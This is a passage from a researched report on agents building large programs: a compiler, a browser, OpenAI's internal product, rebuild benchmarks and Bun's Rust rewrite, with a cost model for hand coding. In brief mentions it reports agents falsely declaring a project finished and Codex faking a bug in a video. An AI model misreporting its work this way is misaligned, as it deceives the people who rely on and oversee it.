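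Dividing the work among 16 agents worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But the Linux kernel was one enormous task, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent could switch more files back to GCC until it found the file that caused the failure. Each agent got a different selection of files, so the agents found different bugs. Later they also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. The same kind of interaction makes features hard to test one at a time.

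The finished compiler can build Linux for three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation", as Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler*. Carlini thought the code, which the agents wrote in Rust, was reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer would write.

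Near the end, the project began to stall in the way vibe coders describe, with new features frequently breaking old ones. Carlini responded by running stricter automatic tests on every change, which made it easier for agents to notice when they had broken something. But when he tried hard to remove the compiler's last limitations, new features and fixes still often broke working code.

One of those limitations came from a requirement that was hard to meet, and had little to do with the project's size. To start up on ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was more than 60 kilobytes, so their compiler hands that step to GCC. The programs the agents' compiler builds are also less efficient than those GCC builds with all its optimisations switched off.

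Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real program. Less than three months after Opus 4.5 came out, Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. Carlini judged that this compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Opus 4.6 is now several generations old.

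### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had written a web browser of more than a million lines across 1,000 files. The agents used trillions of tokens. If Lin and Carlini counted tokens the same way, the browser took at least 900 times as many as Carlini's compiler, for about ten times as much code.

Most of the difficulty was in getting the agents to work together. Wilson Lin, who led the project at Cursor, describes five designs in a follow-up (Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*):

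- One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a plan and worked through it while Lin told it to keep going. It lost track of the plan and repeatedly announced success when the browser was far from finished.
- Many agents with equal roles claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty of them got through about as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also stuck to small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.
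- A planner set the goals, a lead agent handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to go on. This was much better, but the whole system moved at the pace of the slowest worker.
- A single lead agent did the planning, delegating, reviewing and merging. With so many jobs at once, it stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project complete too early.
- In the final version, planners divide the project into areas, give each area to another planner if it is still too big, and write no code. A worker gets one task, completes it in its own copy of the code, and sends the planner a report that includes any doubts.

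The final system ran for a week without help, making about 10 million tool calls. At its peak, it saved around 1,000 sets of changes an hour. Lin's comparison of the five designs is informal because he also switched from Claude to OpenAI's models along the way, which may explain some of the differences.

Carlini's 16 agents also had equal roles, and they did well without a leader until they reached the kernel. This was probably because his failing tests had already split the work into separate pieces. Lin didn't have a list of separate pieces at the start, so an agent had to take responsibility for dividing the work.

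The browser opened real web pages, with visible faults. Willison found a garbled name on one tab and a huge plus sign beside the search button on Google's home page, according to Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), which reposts his remarks. He had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and thought that date might be three years too late. Lin never intended the browser for outside users.

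Cursor had agents working on other large programs. A GitBook copy of *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* lists an imitation of Excel with 1.6 million lines of code, a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million, and a tool for Java programmers with 550,000. The list doesn't cover how well any of them works, so it shows only that agents can keep adding code at that scale.

### OpenAI's internal product

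Unlike the compiler and the browser, which were experiments, OpenAI's program has users. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small team began in late August 2025 under the rule that no person would write any of its code. Five months later, hundreds of people at OpenAI had used it, some daily, and a few outsiders were trying an early version. Its million lines include documentation and internal tools as well as the application.

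The agents produced about ten merged pull requests a day, averaging nearly 700 lines each. Three engineers could hardly have read all of that code, and the team didn't require them to. Other agents did most of the code review. The engineers decided what to build next, turned users' comments into conditions the software had to meet, and checked the outcome.

Ryan Lopopolo, one of the engineers, attributes the slow early progress to missing tools and structure. When an agent failed, the engineers worked out what it lacked and had an agent add that to the project. They almost never just told it to try again.

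People's time for testing then became the bottleneck, so the team let agents do more of the testing. An agent could start its own copy of the application for each change, operate it in a browser, and search its logs. It could then check whether it had met a request such as starting the service in under 800 milliseconds. By February 2026, a single prompt could lead an agent to reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a second video, and merge the change. Such a video isn't proof, though, as Dan Luu found when Codex faked a bug in one.

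Lopopolo estimates that building the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. His estimate may be well off, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. He says nobody knows whether the design of such a program will stay coherent over several years. The arrangement depends on tools the team built for this project, and he warns against assuming it would work elsewhere without a similar investment.

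### Rebuilding programs that already exist

The best measurements of agents working alone on large programs come from tasks where they rebuild existing software. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, uses 25 programs, including data tools, compression programs and interpreters for programming languages. An agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and can run the original program as often as it likes, but it can't see the source code or use the internet.

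The new program has to print exactly what the original prints in hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees some of these tests (34% on average), so it can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. Epoch AI explains that the evaluators also run the finished code on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, so the code can't call the original to do the work.

One of the programs is gotree, which biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would make the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week.

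No model has officially solved gotree, the benchmark's best-known success, because a task counts as solved only if every test passes. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual way of editing dates.

At the launch in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 had solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar. Models that failed a task still usually passed at least 90% of its tests.

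Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly and another four with more than 99% of tests passing. These figures count the best run by any model on each program. The successes include pkl, a configuration language from Apple that has 61,000 lines of code. The models had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

The original's line count is a poor guide to difficulty here too. One target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders the columns of a table, yet Clark gives its size as 87,000 lines. Most of those presumably belong to the larger toolkit it comes from.

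Epoch AI now keeps a harder leaderboard without the small programs. It uses 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, and allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Its scores aren't comparable with those from the launch. The seven-day limit would have cut short one earlier run, in which a model worked for 19 days without human help at a cost of $2,600.

All the publicly released targets are open-source programs, so the models had probably seen much of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they apparently had memorised. Memorisation may still have raised the scores somewhat.

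Agents score far lower on a similar test, Mercor's *ProgramBench*. It covers 100 programs, from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the video software FFmpeg, and the best score in August 2026 was 4.3%. Some of the programs are very large, and agents start with only the original program and its documentation, while those in MirrorCode can also run some of the tests as they work. Either difference could explain much of the gap, but nobody has measured their effects separately.

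### Products with no original to copy

When an agent rewrites an existing program, nobody has to decide what the new version should do. Suppose the illustrator from earlier wants her invoicing app in a different programming language. An agent could run her 400 old invoices through both versions and compare every total, date and PDF. If any differ, the new version is wrong, and the agent can keep fixing it until they all match. But if she asks for user accounts for Sam and the bookkeeper, the old version has none to compare against. She has to decide what the bookkeeper may change, and the agent can check its work only against what she has told it.

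The large builds differ in the same way. Carlini's agents had GCC and decades of compiler tests. The browser had published web standards, which come with ready-made tests that Willison called "the cheat code" when he made his prediction. OpenAI's product is the only one of the three whose requirements came from its users as it grew. It also took the most human work, somewhere between 15 and 35 months of engineers' time.

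Changes to old code can also have an original to match, if the aim is to keep the program's behaviour and replace the code underneath. In Lin's experiment on Cursor's own editor, agents moved the interface from one framework to another over more than three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automated tests, but Lin said it still needed careful review. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) said that the new models had helped its engineers with "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", but didn't describe any.

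Rewriting a badly designed system is harder because the agent must work out which behaviour to keep. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) uses Proof, an online document service that kept crashing after launch and locked users out of their work. Agents must redesign the part that lets several people edit at once. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 91, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. Two experienced engineers scored 89 and 96.

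This is only one task, but it suggests that an agent may now be able to rescue a project that has stalled because of its structure, at least when someone recognises the cause and asks for a new structure. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 when it carried out a plan written by Opus 4.7, which suggests that Opus 4.7 lost many of its points carrying out the work rather than planning it.

### Specifications and tests

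The engineers behind these builds credit their success to much the same practices, though hardly anyone has tested them one at a time. Lin came to see the written instructions as crucial because the agents followed them exactly, even when they were bad. Told to implement the web standards, agents worked on features that hardly any page uses. The instructions didn't mention loading speed at first, so the agents neglected it until the instructions required it and time limits enforced it.

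A more serious omission was that the specification didn't say what the browser would need to do later. The first version only had to show pages without JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, so the agents arrived at a design that suited those pages but could not be extended into a full browser. Lin calls this a failure of the specification. A vibe coder would find it hard to avoid, because few people know at the start what their program will need to do a year later.

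Lin reports that prohibitions in prompts, such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations", worked better than reminders to finish the job. Asking for "20-100 tasks" also produced much more ambitious plans than asking for many. He observed this in one project, though, and didn't measure the effect of each change.

Controlled studies suggest that a good specification prevents some failures but not others. The scripts in Uddin's study relied less on invented values when the request was complete. Errors still accumulated in BOBA and FeatureArc, where every request came with a detailed specification.

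Tests can catch the errors that a specification doesn't prevent, as long as the agent that wrote the code didn't also write the tests. Carlini took most of his from existing test suites. He says the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

The measured benefit of outside tests is modest so far, but the agents in BOBA learned only that something was wrong. Carlini's agents learned which test had failed and why, and could run the tests as often as they needed. Detailed feedback on demand should help more, but no experiment in this area has compared the two kinds of feedback.

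The builders disagree about how strictly to check agents' changes. Carlini tightened his checks so that no change could break existing code. Lin tried requiring every set of changes to be fully correct, but found that the whole system stalled. Many agents would try to fix the same typo and get in each other's way. He let small errors through instead, and reports that other agents soon fixed them and that the number of errors stayed low and steady.

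The kind of error may explain why these experiences differ. A typo that stops the program from compiling is obvious to the next agent, so it doesn't last long. A silent fault like Sam's missing reminders can mislead later work for months. Lin's tolerance for errors therefore doesn't justify skipping tests that would catch silent ones. He also thinks a separate, cleaned-up copy is needed before any release.

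### Modules, types and scheduled clean-up

OpenAI's team enforced a strict structure from early on. Within each area of the product, the code is arranged in a fixed series of layers, from data definitions at the bottom to screens at the top, and each layer may rely only on those below it. In the invoicing app, the search page could use the code that finds invoices, but that code couldn't depend on the search page, so a change to the page couldn't break the reminders.

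Agents don't always follow such a rule if it is only written down, so the team had them write programs that check it automatically. When a change breaks the rule, the check adds an error message to the agent's context with instructions for fixing the problem. Lopopolo says companies normally put off this kind of structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but teams using agents need it almost from the start.

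Cursor's agents split the browser into many self-contained packages partway through a later run. This left the code badly broken, but the agents had it working again within a few days. They then did several times as much work, because small changes no longer required recompiling so much of the browser. In early 2025, Daniel Bentes couldn't get his tools to refactor across many components, so agents had improved a great deal at this within a year.

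Types help in a similar way. A type specifies what kind of data a piece of code accepts, such as a date or an amount of money, and in many languages the compiler rejects code that supplies anything else. OpenAI's team requires agents to check the form of any data that enters the system, so that they can't build on guesses about it. The agent-built compiler and browser are written in Rust, which is strict about types. No one has yet rebuilt either in a less strict language to measure how much the strictness helped.

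Structure still decays, because agents copy the code they find, including the bad parts. OpenAI's engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but this took too much time as the output grew. They then wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using one shared function instead of several private copies, and had agents search for violations regularly. An engineer can approve most of the resulting repairs in under a minute. Carlini likewise gave one of his agents the sole job of merging duplicate code.

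Experiments don't yet show that this effort is worthwhile. Tidier code didn't make later changes succeed more often on SlopCodeBench. But programs there went through at most eight rounds of change, and those in BOBA went through 20, while OpenAI's product had taken in about 1,500 pull requests. A benefit that appears only after a few hundred changes wouldn't show up in either benchmark. For a program that will be changed ten times, regular clean-up is probably a waste of money.

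### Instruction files and review by agents

OpenAI's team began with one very long instruction file, AGENTS.md, and it failed. It took up space in the agents' context that the task and the code needed, and so many rules were marked as important that agents missed the ones that mattered. Parts of the file soon went out of date, and automatic checks couldn't identify which parts.

The team replaced it with a table of contents, about 100 lines long, that points to separate documents on the design, the plans and the known technical debt. Automatic checks catch broken links, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. The team also added decisions that people had made in chat messages to these documents so that agents could find and use them.

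In the research that Farrag cites, instruction files did little to help agents on benchmarks. This may be less of a contradiction than it looks, because benchmark tasks usually come with everything the agent needs, so a file has little to add. A real product has rules that nobody could guess from the code. One line saying that no two invoices may share a number would help the illustrator more than ten pages of advice on good programming.

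Review by other agents is common in these builds, but its value is uncertain. In OpenAI's project, the agent that writes a change keeps revising it until all the reviewing agents approve it. But in the BOBA study, models that judged finished work did barely better than guessing. Reviewers that can run the application, as OpenAI's can, might do better, but Lopopolo gives no figures for how many faults OpenAI's reviewers catch.

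Reviewing code with agents can also cost far more than writing it. In May 2026, three developers ran about 100 Codex agents to review every proposed change, problem report and commit in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The bill for 30 days was about $1.3 million, according to Michels and colleagues. That is about 65 times what Carlini's compiler cost. The developers defended the spending as deliberate.

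People can instead read a small part of the code themselves. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, published on Martin Fowler's website in response to OpenAI's report, argues that a good harness should direct human attention to where it matters most and need not remove people altogether. In the invoicing app, people would read the code that decides who may see an invoice, numbers the invoices, or deletes records. A programmer could probably read those parts in an hour. There is little evidence that this helps, since Xia and Miller's comparison of projects with more and less review found only a weak effect.

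### Where vibe coding ends

Someone who never looks at code can still use several of these practices. The illustrator can keep an up-to-date list of what the app must do. She can work out the correct totals for 20 real invoices by hand and have the agent turn them into tests. She can also ask the agent to clean up the code after every ten features. She is still vibe coding, because she judges the app by what it does. But she can't tell whether a clean-up has made the code tidier, only whether the 20 invoices still come out right.

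She would be doing AI-assisted programming rather than vibe coding if she read the permission code before accepting it, or if she used her understanding of the code to decide how to divide the app into modules. If she can't program, she would have to pay someone to do either.

The large builds only partly resemble vibe coding. People may never have read much of the code, but the developers used their knowledge of programming to design the checks on it instead of writing it themselves. Carlini knew enough about compilers to use GCC to isolate faults, and OpenAI's engineers knew which layers a large product needs. Someone without that knowledge could copy the few lines of code that ran Carlini's agents in a loop, but wouldn't know what to test.

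Even Carlini, who used to break into companies' software for a living to find weaknesses before criminals did, was uneasy about the result. He warns that when agents work alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves.

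## When is writing the code by hand cheaper?

Writing code by hand is cheaper when a person already knows the code and either the change is tiny or an agent will probably fail at it. METR's first trial suggests that this was true of a lot of expert work in early 2025. It is probably true of much less with the models of late 2026. It is almost never true for someone who can't program, because they would have to hire a programmer.

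### A simple cost model

Suppose a programmer tries prompting first and writes the code by hand if that fails. The expected cost depends on five quantities:

- H is the cost of writing the change by hand.
- c is the cost of one prompted attempt, including the time to check it.
- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- n is the number of attempts before the programmer gives up.
- r is the cost of cleaning up after giving up.

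expected cost = c(1 − (1 − p)^n)/p + (1 − p)^n(H + r)

The first part is c times the average number of attempts. In the second part, (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the programmer has to clean up and then do the work by hand.

In an invented example, a programmer who knows the illustrator's invoicing app has two changes to make. Either one would take 60 minutes by hand, and the programmer gives up on prompting after three attempts.

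The easy change is to show due dates in the list of invoices. Each attempt takes 15 minutes and has an 80% chance of success, and cleaning up would take 30 minutes. The programmer needs 1.24 attempts on average, or 18.6 minutes, and the small chance of three failures adds 0.7 minutes. Prompting therefore takes about 19 minutes on average.

The hard change is to fix a fault that occasionally sends a client the same reminder twice. Each attempt has a 30% chance of success and takes 30 minutes because the fault is hard to reproduce. Cleaning up would take an hour. The attempts take 65.7 minutes on average, and the 34% chance of three failures adds 41.2 minutes. The total is about 107 minutes, so the programmer should fix the fault by hand.

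The answer also depends on who is doing the work, since H is low only for someone who knows the code:

| Time by hand | Due dates, prompting first | Double reminders, prompting first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 19 minutes | 107 minutes |
| 8 hours | 23 minutes | 251 minutes |

A programmer who needs ten minutes should write both changes by hand. A newcomer who would need a day to learn the code should prompt for both, even though prompting for the reminder fix fails a third of the time. A newcomer would also write worse prompts and miss more mistakes, so the real gap is smaller than the table shows.

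### After a failed attempt

The formula wrongly treats attempts as independent. Each failure is evidence that this agent can't solve this problem. Suppose the agent can fix half of all faults like the double reminder, succeeding 60% of the time on each attempt, and can never fix the other half. The first attempt still has a 30% chance of success, but the chance falls to 17% after one failure and 8% after two. The expected time with three attempts is then 132 minutes instead of 107.

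After a failed attempt, another is worthwhile only if p is greater than c ÷ (H + r). For the reminder fault, that threshold is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%, so the programmer should stop after the first failure. A second attempt makes more sense if the programmer can add new information, such as a log of both reminders going out.

Saving the project before prompting lets the programmer discard a failed attempt in seconds, which reduces r to almost zero. For a single attempt at the reminder fault, this lowers the chance of success needed to justify trying from 75% to 50%.

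### What tokens cost

For most programmers, tokens are a small part of c. Anthropic says its coding agent costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, and 90% of users spend less than $30 a day. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 a day, with 90% of users below $12.

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking such spending, reports a steeper rise from a lower start. At a typical company, the median user's monthly bill rose from about $5 in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. The average across all users in May was higher, at $248, because a few people spent far more than the rest. The 99th percentile was $2,452.

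Jellyfish puts a junior US developer's salary at about $12,500 a month, or roughly $600 per working day. At that rate, $13 of tokens equals about ten minutes of the developer's pay, and a monthly bill of $2,452 equals about four days.

Bills have risen even though the price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary with the test and the period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found 9- to 900-fold. If the 13-fold rate holds, a small Rails task that cost $1.20 in September 2026 would cost about nine cents in September 2027 with a model equally good at it.

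But most people switch to stronger models and give agents longer jobs rather than keep buying the same ability. A new model can also cost more even if the price per token stays the same. Jellyfish found that Claude Opus 4.7 divides text into more tokens than Opus 4.6 did, which raised users' weekly costs by 15% to 21%. Agents also reread a lot of code. In Jellyfish's data, 96% of all tokens are stored context that the harness sends again, though providers charge only about a tenth of the normal input price for them.

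Under a spending cap, tokens can matter more than their price in minutes of work suggests. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes conversations with more than 50 companies, most of which now limit what employees spend. Uber set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee after using up its annual budget in four months. Stripe and Workday allow about $2,000, while one aerospace manufacturer allows $250, which some of its heaviest users used up in four days. At many of these companies, most employees stay far below their limit. Managers at a games studio quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *token spend breaks budgets* consider even $200 a month per developer too expensive.

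Gartner (2026) predicts that AI coding costs will pass the average developer's salary by 2028. Based on Jellyfish's figures, the average bill would have to grow about 50-fold to match even a junior US developer's salary. Heavy users have shown that bills this large are possible, but a company would pay that much for every developer only if the agents did several people's work.

### What checking costs

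A person's time is usually the larger part of c. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) gives figures from the main codebase of Mergify, which sells tools for merging code. Its engineers each opened 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 and 2.7 in 2026, but each reviewer could handle no more than before.

Reviewers who can't keep up may stop reading carefully. In *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, Greiler cites a report from Salesforce that code volume rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 1,000 changed lines. Review time for the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, which Salesforce took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with every change. In *New trend*, Gergely has heard of engineers who approve a change whenever an AI reviewer leaves no real comments.

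It is harder to say how many hours review takes. Nijat's *The Review Bottleneck* gives 11.4 hours a week for reviewing AI-generated code and 9.8 for writing new code, but it doesn't name the survey, and it promotes a code review product. The Faros data behind the fivefold rise in review time have a better basis, covering 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. But those review times can include time spent waiting.

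According to Tech Trenches, reading code can take more effort than writing it because the writer has already done the thinking, while a reviewer has to work out the reasoning from the finished code. If that is right, a person who knows exactly what to write may finish sooner by writing it by hand.

A better model would help more with the reminder fault than faster checking would. Halving the time each attempt takes would cut the expected total from 107 minutes to 74, which is still longer than the hour needed to fix the fault by hand. Raising the chance of success to 80% would cut it to 38 minutes.

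### Which tasks to do by hand

Tiny edits are the clearest case for writing code by hand. Claude Fable 5.1 typically took 5.4 minutes on a small Rails task, so a programmer who can correct a label in one minute gains nothing by asking the agent to do it. The programmer can do something else while the agent works, but attention is limited, and 84% of the users in Jellyfish's data never run more than two agents at once.

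A bug that has survived several attempted fixes is also a good candidate for fixing by hand, for anyone who can find it, especially if the failed fixes are still in the code.

Performance work can be cheaper by hand or with an agent, depending on whether a test can measure the problem. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, considers Claude Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions", as Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* A reward function is an automatic score for the result. If a page takes three seconds to load and a test can time it, an agent can try one change after another and keep whatever helps. But if the page is slow only when 200 customers arrive at once and no test recreates that, somebody has to understand the cause first.

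An unusual programming language could lower p, since models have been trained on less of it. Denisov-Blanch found almost no gain from AI on complex work in languages such as COBOL in early 2025. But if the language is only unfamiliar to the programmer, H rises, which makes the agent the better choice. So an expert in a rare language may do best by hand, while a beginner in a popular one is better off prompting.

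Unclear requirements make p hard even to define, because nobody can say what would count as success. Writing the code by hand may force the programmer to notice the missing decisions, but it doesn't solve the problem. A quick prompted prototype can also expose them, and it takes little effort if its owner is willing to throw it away.

When mistakes would take a long time to put right, the comparison should include the expected repair time. Suppose an unnoticed mistake in the app's tax calculation would take 40 hours to put right, and prompted code is two percentage points more likely than handwritten code to contain one. That adds 48 minutes to the expected time for prompting. Prompting for a change as easy as the due dates saves only 41 minutes, so the programmer should write a tax change of that difficulty by hand. If the agent made fewer unnoticed mistakes than the programmer, including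 repair time would favour the agent.

### Programmers who went back and programmers who stopped

Some programmers have returned to writing code by hand, though often for reasons other than saving time. In *After two years of vibecoding, I'm back to writing by hand*, Moncany describes spending three full days refactoring code that a coding agent had written in 20 minutes for ListingVid, his video tool for estate agents (Moncany). The code worked but was terribly structured. The formula would count that attempt as a success and leave out the three days, so it understates the work that prompting takes for any program that has to last.

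In *I'm no longer using coding assistants on personal projects*, Sethi (2026) explains that he has given up coding assistants for his own projects and doesn't plan to stop writing code by hand any time soon. He does think models now write code at least as well as a junior-to-intermediate developer in most areas, and he says programmers who refuse to learn about them are harming their careers.

Satisfaction and worry also influence whether people write code by hand. *Coding Without AI Will Become a Hobby* (2026) compares handwritten code to slowly made coffee, and describes Claude Code as fast and amazing but leaving the feeling that "there's nothing left at the end". In *From AI doomer to handwriting code again*, Selimov recalls trying different ways to vibe code for months while growing more anxious about being replaced. He began to change his mind after reading how Hashimoto works. These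 are good reasons to write code by hand, but they don't show that it costs less.

Other programmers have largely stopped writing code by hand, and their reasons have more to do with time and effort. Julien Danjou ships a program written in Rust, a language he can roughly follow but couldn't write from scratch. As he explains in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* (Danjou), a model wrote most of it, and the work took a month of review. Writing it by hand would have taken him a great deal of work, since he would have had to learn the language first.

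Peter Steinberger, who announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, has also mostly stopped reading code. Osmani's guide to code review quotes him as saying that he watches the agent's output go by and sometimes looks at key parts. Osmani associates this approach with people who work alone and rely on tests.

### Repair, refactor or regenerate

The owner of a stalled project can repair the fault, refactor the code around it, or have an agent rewrite the program from scratch. No experiment has compared all three on the same projects.

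Repair takes the least work when someone can identify the fault. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, agents did worse when they inherited a failed attempt, so the project's owner should go back to the last working version and try again from there. That helps only if the mistake is recent and the owner saved a copy of that version.

Refactoring suits a project where one bad structure keeps causing new faults, as in Every's redesign task, which Claude Fable 5 handled well. In *Cleaning up after AI rockstar developers*, Skinner (2026) draws on long experience of rescuing other people's code. He finds vibe-coded projects worse than the work of one show-off programmer because an agent wrote each part in a separate conversation, while the programmer at least had some design in mind. Sometimes, he says, the code has too many problems to ever fix. He sells this kind of help and gives no figures.

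The best evidence on rewriting comes from Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, its creator, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust. The project hadn't stalled, but its team kept fixing the same kinds of memory error, many of which Rust's compiler rejects or its automatic clean-up prevents. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the work:

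1. He spent about three hours with Claude turning his knowledge of both languages into a translation guide.
2. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files, with one agent writing each new file, two looking for mistakes and another applying corrections.
3. About 64 agents then translated the rest. The reviewing agents saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.
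4. The agents fixed thousands of compiler errors, then worked through failing tests until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

This took 11 days and about $165,000 of tokens at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. By Jellyfish's figure, three junior developers would earn $450,000 in that time, so the tokens cost less than half that. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and as Willison points out, he didn't have to pay the bill.

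The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster. It also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. The original code updated a list inside a check, which Zig ran in every build. Rust drops such checks from the version users receive, so the list wasn't updated there, even though the developers' test builds worked correctly.

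Gergely thinks others can repeat this if they have an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and the money for tokens. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and they could run unchanged against the new version because they were written in TypeScript. A stalled vibe-coded project usually has neither the engineer nor the tests.

Sumner also kept Bun's design, so his team could still navigate the code. Someone rewriting a stalled project usually wants a different design, which is harder. Programmers also disagree on how to carry out a rewrite. Sumner translated everything at once to avoid temporary code, while Danjou is replacing his program one command at a time.

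Claude Fable 5.2 spent only about 41 minutes and $22 on each app in Vibe Code Bench. The owner of a small app that has stalled could therefore write down everything it should do, including rules learned from earlier mistakes, and have a model rebuild it for less than a programmer earns in an hour. Moving the saved data and checking the new version would probably cost more than the code.

### Reading and designing by hand

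People who say they have stopped writing code by hand often still read and design it. Sumner read much of the new Rust code alongside the old Zig code and spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that had produced the code rather than fix the code by hand. Skinner recommends that programmers lead the design, ask for small pieces at a time, and sometimes write the code themselves.

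Better models will probably make it uneconomical to write code by hand before they make it uneconomical to read or design it by hand. As p approaches 100%, the expected cost of prompting approaches c, and as tokens get cheaper, c becomes mostly the cost of a person's time. Writing by hand is then cheaper only when it takes less time than asking and checking. In the due-dates example, where each attempt takes 15 minutes, that means changes that take less than 15 minutes to write by hand.

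Developers may also read less code. Gergely reports that companies are looking for ways to verify code without reviewing it, through more thorough tests or mathematical proof, though he describes their solutions as experiments. Design is harder to hand over, because somebody has to decide what the program should do before anyone can verify it. Models still fall short on work that needs this kind of judgment. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*).
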